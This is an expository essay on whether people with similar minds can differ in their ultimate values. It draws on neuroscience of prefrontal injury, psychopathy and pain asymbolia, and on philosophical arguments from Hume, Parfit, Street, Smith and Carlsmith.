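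Unlike people injured as adults, these two also reasoned poorly about morality. When the researchers asked them about Heinz and the drug, they talked mostly about avoiding punishment, which put them at Kohlberg's preconventional level. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who generally didn't steal or attack anyone and mostly harmed themselves through bad decisions.

The contrast suggests that people need emotion to learn moral values, but can keep the knowledge if the emotional system fails later. This fits Hoffman's view that children internalise rules by feeling bad about the distress they cause. A child whose injury prevents this learning may hear the same rules as her siblings without coming to care about them. The two cases are awkward for Kohlberg's theory, because neither patient reached the conventional level despite normal intelligence and a good home.

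But the injury may also cause harm indirectly. A girl who ignores punishment loses friends and exhausts her teachers, so she misses many of the experiences from which other children learn. By the time she is 20, nobody can separate the direct effects of the injury from the effects of growing up with it.

Two patients could also be atypical. Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, therefore examined all seven people in the Iowa registry whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before about age five. Six had severe social problems, while none of the seven comparison patients with childhood injuries elsewhere in the brain did. The exception, a nine-year-old girl, got on fairly well at school and at home.

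This confirmation is not fully independent, because two of the seven appear from their ages and injuries to be the patients from 1999. The psychologist who rated everyone's behaviour also knew the study's purpose. The six people with severe social problems were all highly impulsive, so some of their misconduct may have come from poor self-control rather than a lack of concern for others.

A later experiment comes closer to testing concern for others. Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues asked people whether they would do various things, such as lie on a CV to get a job. Eight participants had injured the ventromedial area of the brain by the age of 16, six had injured it as adults, nine had early injuries elsewhere in the brain, and 12 were healthy (Ulu, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, 2014). According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal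 cortex is critical* (2014), people with early ventromedial injuries said yes to selfish wrongs more often than any other group. Those injured before the age of five did so most often, while those injured as adults rarely did.

People with early injuries answered like everyone else when a lie would save others from harm. They seem to give some weight to other people's welfare, but too little when it conflicts with their own interests. In Schwartz's terms, this would mean that they value benevolence but rank it lower than most people do.

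The age trend comes from only eight people, so one or two unusual patients could have produced it. Someone might also answer yes to "Would you do this?" while thinking the act wrong, so the answers don't directly measure moral judgement. The Heinz interviews from 1999 are better evidence of that, but they involved only two people. People with early injuries differ from others in their brains, their emotional learning and probably their moral reasoning. Studying them can therefore show what a child needs to acquire values, but not whether similar minds can hold different ones.

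### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a diagnosis for people who are callous, deceitful and impulsive and feel little guilt. They resemble the Iowa patients in some ways, but their brains usually look normal on an ordinary scan. The psychologist James Blair suggested in the 1990s that they lack a normal reaction to other people's distress. On his theory, which Decety (2011) summarises, most people find another person's fear or sadness unpleasant, so it works like a punishment and they learn to avoid whatever causes it.

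Children who don't learn this way should have trouble telling harmful acts from breaches of convention, the distinction that Turiel studied. In 1995 Blair put Turiel's questions to offenders in British secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that those with psychopathy struggled to separate the two. Unexpectedly, they treated breaches of convention like harmful acts, rather than the reverse. They said that wearing pyjamas to school, like hitting someone, would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed, in which case their answers didn't show what they really thought.

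Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues tried to prevent this in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners that half the wrongs on a list were moral and half were conventional, so anyone who called everything moral would get half the answers wrong. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores sorted the list as well as those with lower scores.

*Psychopaths and blame* objects that the hint made the task easier, since a clever prisoner could work out the answers from how other people talk. Intelligence did account for 54% of the differences in performance. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores made no difference, but those who scored higher on the emotional part of the diagnosis, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, did worse. Blair's idea may therefore be right about people with little emotional response to others, even if it isn't true of everyone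 with the diagnosis.

Moral dilemmas gave similar results. In 2010, researchers compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people, and all three groups thought it worse to harm someone by physical contact than from a distance. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The first half of this conclusion has fairly good support. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled the research and found only weak correlations, of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

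The second half goes beyond the evidence from these dilemmas, which didn't measure caring. Other studies come nearer to it:

- People with strong psychopathic traits were more willing than others to say they *would* sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable, according to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*.
- In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, high scorers judged physical harm much as other people did but were more accepting of frightening someone.
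- When Taber-Thomas and his colleagues reanalysed data on prisoners, those with psychopathy were more likely than the others to accept selfish wrongs.

Standard dilemmas set one victim against several, so a person can answer them normally without giving up anything. Psychopathic people seem to differ more from other people when the question is about their own conduct or another person's fear. Even then, it may be too strong to say they don't care. Scheffer and colleagues cite research in which psychopathic offenders showed little empathy unless researchers encouraged it, which suggests they can share other people's feelings but seldom do so unprompted.

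All of this depends on who counts as a psychopath. Clinicians usually use the psychologist Robert Hare's 20-item checklist, which scores each item 0, 1 or 2. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* gives the usual threshold as 30. Two people who each score 2 on 15 items would both reach it, but they might share only ten of those traits. The checklist also counts past misconduct, so it's partly circular to say that people behave badly because they are psychopaths. In 2020 the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and two colleagues reviewed the evidence and found little support for the belief that people with high scores have no conscience.

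Many psychopathic offenders are much like other people in knowledge and reasoning, yet they seem to rank others' welfare lower. That is some evidence that people who reason alike can still differ in their values. But if Blair is right, these offenders don't experience another person's fear as most of us do, and that may be why their values differ.

### Pain without distress

Avoiding pain seems to depend less on learning than almost anything else people care about, and Pugh counted it among his primary values. Yet people with pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with the condition in 1928. She could tell sharp from dull, but barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and she never tried to get away. Schilder had recorded eleven cases by 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia*, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior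 Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total so far at about 30.

In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues reported on six stroke patients. None pulled away from painful stimuli, and their emotional responses were missing or inappropriate. They didn't flinch at threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. They seemed unable to learn how to protect themselves.

Philosophers disagree about what such patients feel. Nikola Grahek argued that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a separate unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation. Colin Klein thinks they feel the same pain as other people but no longer care what happens to their bodies. The patients' indifference to threats supports Klein's view. A fist that hasn't landed causes no pain, so a lack of unpleasantness in their pain can't explain why they ignore it. Grahek's defenders would have to say that the strokes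 also damaged something else.

David Bain combines the two views. He agrees with Klein that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, but thinks this stops their pain from being unpleasant. On his view, pain feels bad partly because it presents damage to the body as bad. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* instead compares the patients with people who feel detached from their own experiences. They notice that a pain is occurring, but it doesn't seem to matter to them.

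If Klein is right, two people can have the same painful experience while only one of them cares about it. Similar experiences would then not guarantee similar values, even about something as basic as pain. If Grahek or Bain is right, the patients don't care because their pain doesn't feel bad. The cases would then not show that people can have the same experience and value it differently, and they would be compatible with the claim that unpleasant pain is felt as bad in itself.

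Asking patients to rate both the strength and the unpleasantness of their pain wouldn't easily settle the dispute. A patient who felt ordinary pain but didn't care about it might give the same low rating for unpleasantness as one whose pain was no longer unpleasant.

The medical evidence is also thin. Researchers have often attributed pain without distress to damage to the *insula*, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a man who lost most of the insula on both sides, along with other areas involved in emotion, and still found pain distressing. It adds that Berthier's patients often had strokes that extended well beyond the insula, that Berthier tested them soon afterwards, and that nobody has replicated the finding. Schilder and Stengel's patient had brain damage that also impaired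 her understanding of speech, so she may not have been able to tell them whether the pain felt bad.

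## Philosophical arguments on whether similar minds can differ in ultimate values

Clinical patients differ from other people in their brains and perhaps in what they feel, so studying them can't show whether two people who knew the same facts and never reasoned badly could still have different ultimate values. Nobody can test this by experiment, because nobody knows every fact or reasons perfectly. Philosophers have used arguments and invented characters instead.

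### Hume on reason and ultimate ends

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He gave a more everyday example in a later book. If a man is asked why he exercises, he'll say he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants that, he'll say that illness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason.

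Hume's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reason tells people what is true, either about the world or about how ideas are related, as in mathematics.
2. A truth moves people to act only if it bears on something they already care about.
3. A basic desire doesn't describe anything, so no truth can contradict it.
4. So reason and knowledge alone can't give anyone an ultimate end, or show that an ultimate end is mistaken.

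This view of reason is common among economists and philosophers, according to a summary of *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence*. Pugh relied on a similar view when he argued that nobody can choose their primary values without a more basic standard.

In 1970 the philosopher Thomas Nagel questioned the second premise. A woman who isn't thirsty packs water because she knows she'll be thirsty tomorrow. Her belief about tomorrow seems enough to give her a new desire. Hume's defenders reply that she must already have cared about her future self. They may be right, but they can give the same reply to any example, so the premise is hard to test.

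Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that any two people actually have different ultimate ends. Hume himself thought that almost everyone has some sympathy for others. If people inherit the same basic desires, they could agree on everything that matters to them without reason producing that agreement.

### The coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. This *ideally coherent Caligula* knows all the facts, chooses effective means, and has no conflicting aims. If he is possible, two flawless reasoners could have opposite ultimate values.

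Some followers of Immanuel Kant deny that Caligula could value torturing people and still be consistent. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats their own choices as worth acting on must value the capacity to choose, and must therefore value it in others too. Caligula would then contradict himself whenever he tortured someone. He could reply that he values only his own capacity to choose. Korsgaard has arguments against that reply, and most of the dispute is about whether they succeed.

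Another objection is that Caligula can't know all the facts unless he knows what torture is like for the victim. Perhaps anyone who imagined it vividly enough would feel sympathy and stop. Many people would, but a sadist enjoys torture partly because he can imagine the victim's suffering so well. Psychopathic offenders also cast doubt on whether knowledge is always enough, since they can often tell right from wrong but seem to give others' welfare less weight.

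In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that "ideally coherent eccentrics" such as Caligula are possible. On her view, what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values and the facts, and different starting values can lead to different conclusions. She thinks we find these characters absurd partly because we don't imagine them in enough detail. We picture a human tyrant, who would also want friends and admiration and would probably regret some of what he did, when a consistent Caligula would be more like an alien.

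Critics object that Street's view gives Caligula a reason to torture people. On her view, someone who cares nothing for others also seems to have no reason to pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if they would lose nothing by doing so. Philosophers broadly agree, as Hopster noted in 2017, that morality has some objective features that a theory should explain. Street can say that the rest of us still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, but she can't say that he is making a mistake.

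The Caligula example is better evidence about reasoning than about people. The story seems consistent, so logic and factual knowledge don't obviously force an agent to care about others. But a consistent story can describe a mind that no human brain could produce. If a consistent Caligula would have to be more like an alien than a human, the example is weak evidence that two *similar* minds could differ that much in their values.

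### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought some ultimate aims are irrational even when they involve no factual mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, unless they will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will be the one feeling it.

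1. The man has no false beliefs, and his aims are consistent.
2. A pain is no less bad because it happens on a Tuesday.
3. It is irrational to ignore a pain because of something that doesn't make it any less bad.
4. So an ultimate aim can be irrational even if the person holding it knows all the facts.

If the argument works, perfectly rational people can't differ in some of the ways that Hume allowed. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the man to people who care less about pains that are further in the future, and said that the man's attitude is only "more obviously arbitrary". Many people, for example, put off a visit to the dentist even though they know the delay will make it more painful.

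Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, was persuaded that ultimate aims can be irrational, but thought that Parfit gave little help in finding general criteria for judging them. It seems arbitrary to care about every day but Tuesday, as in Parfit's example, but it is less clear that caring more about one's own pain than a stranger's is arbitrary. Caligula's cruelty needn't involve any odd exceptions either. Parfit's example might therefore rule out only a few strange values and leave all the common disagreements unresolved, which is a serious limitation.

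#### Does he suffer on Tuesdays?

Street replied that the man stops seeming irrational once we specify what happens to him when Tuesday comes. On one reading, at midnight he starts to care about his pain and regrets his earlier choice. His Monday self and his Tuesday self are then almost like two people at war, with the first arranging for the second to suffer.

On the other reading, he doesn't care about his pain even while it is happening. Street imagined a creature who evolved to become detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk who can walk calmly over hot coals. It makes sense for him to schedule operations for Tuesdays, because he won't really suffer then.

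Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objected that this creature doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. His experience of pain changes on Tuesdays, so he may just be trying to avoid suffering like everyone else.

To find out, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would make the Tuesday suffering feel exactly as it would on any other day, perhaps by convincing him that it's Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

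Chappell is right that Street's creature isn't the Tuesday man Parfit had in mind. But the judgment that Parfit's man is irrational still rests on intuition, and Street could reply that our intuitions about someone so unlike us are unreliable. The exchange is more useful for what it suggests about suffering. We can easily understand the creature only because his pain doesn't bother him, and it is much harder to imagine a mind that suffers just as we do and doesn't object.

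### Would ideal reasoners converge?

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would hold similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments, and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest. He needed this claim because he believed there are objective truths about what people have reason to want. If people still disagreed under these conditions, it would be hard to see why anyone should trust their own sense of these truths.

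Parfit tried to show that the best versions of three rival families of moral theory agree about which acts are wrong. One is based on Kant's ethics, another on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the third on rules that would have the best results. He compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) describes Parfit's claim as part of a defence against the argument that moral disagreement is too deep for there to be moral truth.

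People who agree completely about how to act might still differ in their ultimate values. Suppose two people agree on exactly when lying is wrong, but one thinks it is wrong because trust makes people happier, while the other thinks people deserve the truth whether or not it makes them happy. They would behave alike but care about different things for their own sake.

Parfit's conditions are also hard to apply. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche sometimes wrote as if great suffering were good. Parfit suggested that Nietzsche didn't always mean this in the sense that conflicts with other people's views, and that ill health had distorted his thinking. Parfit may be right, but if the main sign of a distorting influence is that someone disagrees, the claim that undistorted people agree becomes true by definition. A fair test would require identifying the distortions before knowing what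 anyone concludes.

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, reached a related view by a different argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant true beliefs, had no false ones, and had made their desires coherent. For example, a man who wants good schools for his own children and for his neighbours' children may find that a general concern for all children explains both desires, and then start to care about children he has never met.

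Smith argued that everyone who did this would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. His evidence is that people argue about what is right as if the question had one answer, and that arguments have sometimes produced wide agreement, as they did about slavery. But economic change, war and political pressure also helped to end slavery, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from reasoning. There can also be more than one way to make the same desires coherent. The father could make his just as coherent by deciding that he owes nothing to his neighbours' children and had only been trying to be polite.

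Street gives essentially this reply to both philosophers. If people start with different values, making each person's values more coherent needn't make those values converge. She adds that evolution and culture shaped people's starting values without being guided by any objective moral truth, so it would be a "striking coincidence" if they had led us to it.

In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell argues that people who believe in objective moral truth should keep that belief and give up the hope that everyone's moral views would converge. Someone who always expects the future to be the opposite of the past could be perfectly consistent but still wrong about tomorrow's sunrise. Caligula may be wrong in the same way. If so, moral truth could exist even if well-informed, coherent people disagreed about it.

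### The argument from experience

Smith and Parfit hoped that reasoning would bring people to agree, but shared feelings might do so more directly. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that people learn that pleasure is good by attending to what it is like, much as they learn that lemon yellow is bright. He doesn't trust moral beliefs formed in other ways because they vary so much. He concludes that pleasure is the only thing we have good grounds for calling good in itself.

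For the question about similar minds, a more modest version is enough:

1. Anyone who attends to severe pain finds that it feels bad.
2. To find that something feels bad in this way is already to value its absence.
3. So people who share the experience of pain share at least one ultimate value.

*The Buddhist problem of value* (2011), a blog post, finds a similar appeal in the work of Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist monk. If someone denies that suffering should end, we can ask whether they want their own to end, and expect them to say yes. But some people would say no, according to the post. Nietzsche thought suffering can make people better, and the writer Penelope Trunk decided she would rather suffer because she found happiness boring.

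These examples are weak counterexamples. Someone who accepts suffering for the sake of strength or an interesting life may still find it bad in itself, just as an athlete dislikes the pain of training. A better counterexample would be a person who wanted severe pain that brought no further benefit and had no pleasant side. People with pain asymbolia might qualify, but only if they feel the same unpleasant pain as everyone else, which philosophers dispute.

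#### My pain and yours

The argument faces a further problem when two people's interests conflict. Suppose two prisoners have the same toothache and there is only one painkiller. Each finds his own pain bad in exactly the same way, so in one sense they share a value, but that value leads each to want the pill for himself.

Sinhababu could answer that introspection shows a man with a toothache that his pain is bad, not merely bad for him, so he ought to think the other prisoner's pain is bad too. But the man has felt only his own pain. To conclude anything about the other prisoner's, he has to assume that it matters in the same way, which an egoist denies.

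Śāntideva tried to fill this gap by denying that there are lasting selves. If nobody owns any suffering, the fact that a pain is mine can't be a reason to relieve it first. But people who reject lasting selves still pull only their own hand out of a fire. They can also doubt that this rejection makes everyone's pain equally important, since it might instead make their own future pain matter less to them.

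The argument from experience is therefore good evidence that people whose pain feels alike will share an aversion to their own pain. It is much weaker evidence that they will all care about everyone's pain, and no evidence that they will share values such as loyalty or knowledge, unless these also have a characteristic feeling that everyone shares.

### Exact duplicates

Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of Marta, atom for atom, in an identical room. Could the copy have different values?

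1. A person's consciousness includes their desires and their sense of what is important.
2. Marta and her copy have exactly the same consciousness.
3. A person's values consist of such desires and feelings of importance.
4. So Marta and her copy have the same values.

The conclusion follows almost by definition, because the argument's definition of consciousness already includes values. Under a narrower definition that covers only sensations, such as colours, sounds and the bare feeling of a pinprick, two people could have the same consciousness and want different things. People who disagree about whether similar consciousness guarantees similar values may therefore disagree only about which definition to use.

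Even exact duplicates can want incompatible outcomes. If only one of the two rooms has enough air, Marta and her copy will each want to be in it. Both would say "I want to live", but "I" refers to a different person for each of them. Their values have the same pattern, like those of the prisoners with toothache, but this doesn't guarantee that they can cooperate.

The duplicates would also stop being exact after a few seconds. One might hear a noise that the other missed, and small differences could add up in the way Pugh expected. Real people are never this alike, and even identical twins often differ in their values. It remains an open question how much difference in values a small difference in minds can produce.

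#### Do a person's surroundings matter?

What people mean by a word can depend on their surroundings. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical. When people there say "water", they mean that chemical, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Two people could therefore be alike in every way that seems relevant and still be talking about different things, and values might work the same way.

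In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this with a thought experiment called *Moral Twin Earth*. They imagined that people's use of words like "good" and "right" ultimately tracks which acts have the best results on Earth, but which acts follow certain duties on Moral Twin Earth. If moral words worked like "water", a visitor who said that lying to save a life was right wouldn't contradict a local who said it was wrong. They would just be using the same word for different things, as when one person uses "bank" for a riverside and another uses it for a business.

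Horgan and Timmons thought this description was clearly wrong, because the visitor and the local seem to disagree. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, explains why the difference in meaning hardly matters in practice. Suppose one community's word applies to killing one person to save five, and the other's applies to letting the five die. Even if both communities know everything about both words, they still have to decide whether to kill the one person.

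This suggests that a change in someone's surroundings can't change what they value just by changing what their words refer to. But the story doesn't show that two duplicates could have different values. Horgan and Timmons explained the difference between the planets partly by saying that people on Moral Twin Earth feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do, so the people who disagree also have different minds.

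Surroundings can still determine whom or what a value is about. If Marta and her copy each remember a daughter, and each has a daughter on her own planet, they love different girls. For most purposes we would say they have the same value, but if both girls were ill and a doctor had only one dose of medicine, each woman would want it for her own daughter.

### Real disagreements

We need evidence about real people to know whether human beings differ this deeply, because invented characters can only show what is conceivable. Many philosophers who believe in moral truth expect careful study to trace most moral disputes to factual errors, bias or bad reasoning. In 2008 John Doris and Alexandra Plakias examined psychological evidence to see whether these explanations were enough.

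Their main example came from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on a *culture of honour* among white men in the American South, in which a man who wants respect has to answer insults, with violence if necessary. In one experiment, an actor bumped into students at the University of Michigan and called them a rude name. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in southerners and 33% in northerners. Without the insult, they rose by similar amounts, 42% and 39%.

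Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and had then challenged him. Southern employers tended to answer more sympathetically than northern ones. There was no such difference when the letter said the applicant had stolen cars instead, so the southerners weren't just more polite or more forgiving of crime in general.

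Doris and Plakias argued that the disagreement reflects a difference in values, because the usual explanations don't fit well. Northerners and southerners agree that the actor's words were an insult. The employers had nothing to gain by sympathising with a stranger who had killed someone, and they showed no sign of reasoning badly.

Critics can find factual disagreements that this account overlooks. Nisbett and Cohen themselves traced the culture of honour to herding. A thief can drive off a whole herd in a night, and where the police are far away, a herdsman who ignores an insult may look like an easy target. Southerners may still believe that a man who doesn't fight back invites worse treatment. If so, southerners and northerners might value safety and respect equally but disagree about how to get them.

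Defenders of Doris and Plakias can point out that the attitude has persisted after the conditions that made it useful disappeared. A modern office worker has no herd to protect, but he may still think that a decent man fights back when insulted. Their critics may call this a habit that would fade on reflection. Stress hormone levels and sympathetic letters don't show who is right, and neither side can do so without asking him whether fighting back would still matter if nobody ever heard about the insult and it made no difference to his safety.

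Doris and Plakias also discussed a study in which Americans and Chinese people considered an official who frames an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The Chinese participants were less likely to say that the official had done wrong and more likely to hold the would-be rioters responsible. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about who caused the harm rather than how much an innocent man's life matters.

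These cases make it plausible that some disagreements would survive better information, but they don't prove it. Surveys can't settle the matter either, because people could differ in their ultimate values even though most nations rank broad values similarly. Parfit's claim is equally hard to confirm, because it is about conditions that nobody has met.

### How alike are human minds?

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on biological grounds that complicated parts of the mind must be nearly universal among humans. Suppose a mental ability needs six genes working together, and each gene is found in 10% of people. Only one person in a million would have all six (0.1⁶), so natural selection could hardly favour the combination. A gene that depends on others is of little use until those others have become common.

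Small variations are still possible. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky thinks people similarly share the same basic emotions and brain design, except possibly where evolution favoured different traits in men and women. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of things found in every known culture, such as humour, promises and sexual jealousy.

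Readers of the essay objected that a gene can spread even when the gene it depends on is found in only 20% of people, though selection for it will be only a fifth as strong. They also argued that some traits are advantageous only while they are rare, so evolution can keep several types of personality in a population. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* cites Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's argument that even if the last 50,000 years were too short for new complex abilities to evolve, minor changes can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

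The larger problem is that shared psychological mechanisms don't guarantee shared values. Almost everyone may be able to feel pity, but one person may feel it for any stranger and another only for relatives. The ability to learn from other people is also complex and universal, and it is one reason children in different societies grow up with different values. Yudkowsky's argument makes a human Caligula seem less likely, but it is little help in predicting how people will rank the things they all care about.

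Yudkowsky has nevertheless suggested that nearly all people can argue about morality on common ground. In a passage quoted in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion, he extends this even to psychopaths. He says that if he learned brain damage had stopped him caring about others, he would take a pill to fix it. He thinks a psychopath who would do the same after learning all the facts still shares a moral outlook with the rest of us, but allows that some might refuse. A psychopath who has never cared about others may see no reason to start, so the argument depends on the shared values it is meant to establish.

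#### Could small differences grow?

In *An even deeper atheism*, part of a series on AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) worries that people who seem alike now could come to hold very different values on reflection. He calls the hope that their values would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Carlsmith argues that people's values are a jumble of feelings and principles, and that when people try to make them consistent, the result may depend on small details of where they start. If Hume is right, facts can't correct an ultimate value the way they can correct a false belief. Slight differences could then lead to very different worlds if people pursued their newly consistent values as far as possible.

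Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland before separating and ending far apart. Most moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and helping them is good, because people developed the theories with such everyday cases in mind.

His most striking example compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often read the same books and think in much the same way, and both would give money to a hospital. But if they could do whatever they liked with the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with happy beings, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

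How much small differences matter depends on what form people's values take. Suppose Mira and Tom each have 100 units of resources to spend on happiness and knowledge. Mira gives happiness a weight of 0.55 and knowledge 0.45, and Tom does the reverse. If they simply add the two goods, Mira's score for a world is

0.55 × happiness + 0.45 × knowledge

If they think a good world needs both, they might multiply instead:

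happiness^0.55 × knowledge^0.45

| How they combine the two goods | Mira's ideal (happiness, knowledge) | Tom's ideal | Tom's score for Mira's ideal, compared with his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both add | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 82% |
| Both multiply | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 98% |
| Mira adds, Tom multiplies | 100, 0 | 45, 55 | 0% |

When both add the values together, a small difference in weights makes them choose opposite worlds, though Tom still thinks Mira's world is fairly good. When both multiply the values, their choices remain close. The result is disastrous when one of them leaves out something the other considers essential. They might never discover this in ordinary life, because schools, hospitals and parks usually provide some of both.

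This fits Carlsmith's examples, which mostly concern people who reject something others find indispensable. He mentions friends who would happily live in a machine that gave them perfect experiences, while Yudkowsky thinks a future without contact with reality would be almost worthless. Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would use such power quite well, and he doesn't conclude that everyone should fear everyone else's values. He thinks much of the danger comes from imagining one person with complete control.

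His readers offered some reasons to expect less divergence. One thought that people's explicit theories are mostly rationalisations, much as Haidt would say. People with opposite views about sacrificing one life to save ten might act alike if they actually had to decide. If so, a person who reflected for long enough might drop the theory and keep the more widely shared feeling behind it. But reflection can also lead people to keep the theory and drop the feeling, as when the student of meat ethics accepts the argument and stops eating meat.

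Another reader pointed out that people often want others to get what those others want. If Mira cares about Tom's wishes as well as his happiness, she won't build a world without knowledge, even if she would hardly miss it herself. This concern could keep people's aims compatible even if their other values diverged, provided that it survived reflection. If Mira came to believe that only happiness matters, she might see Tom's wish for knowledge as something to cure.
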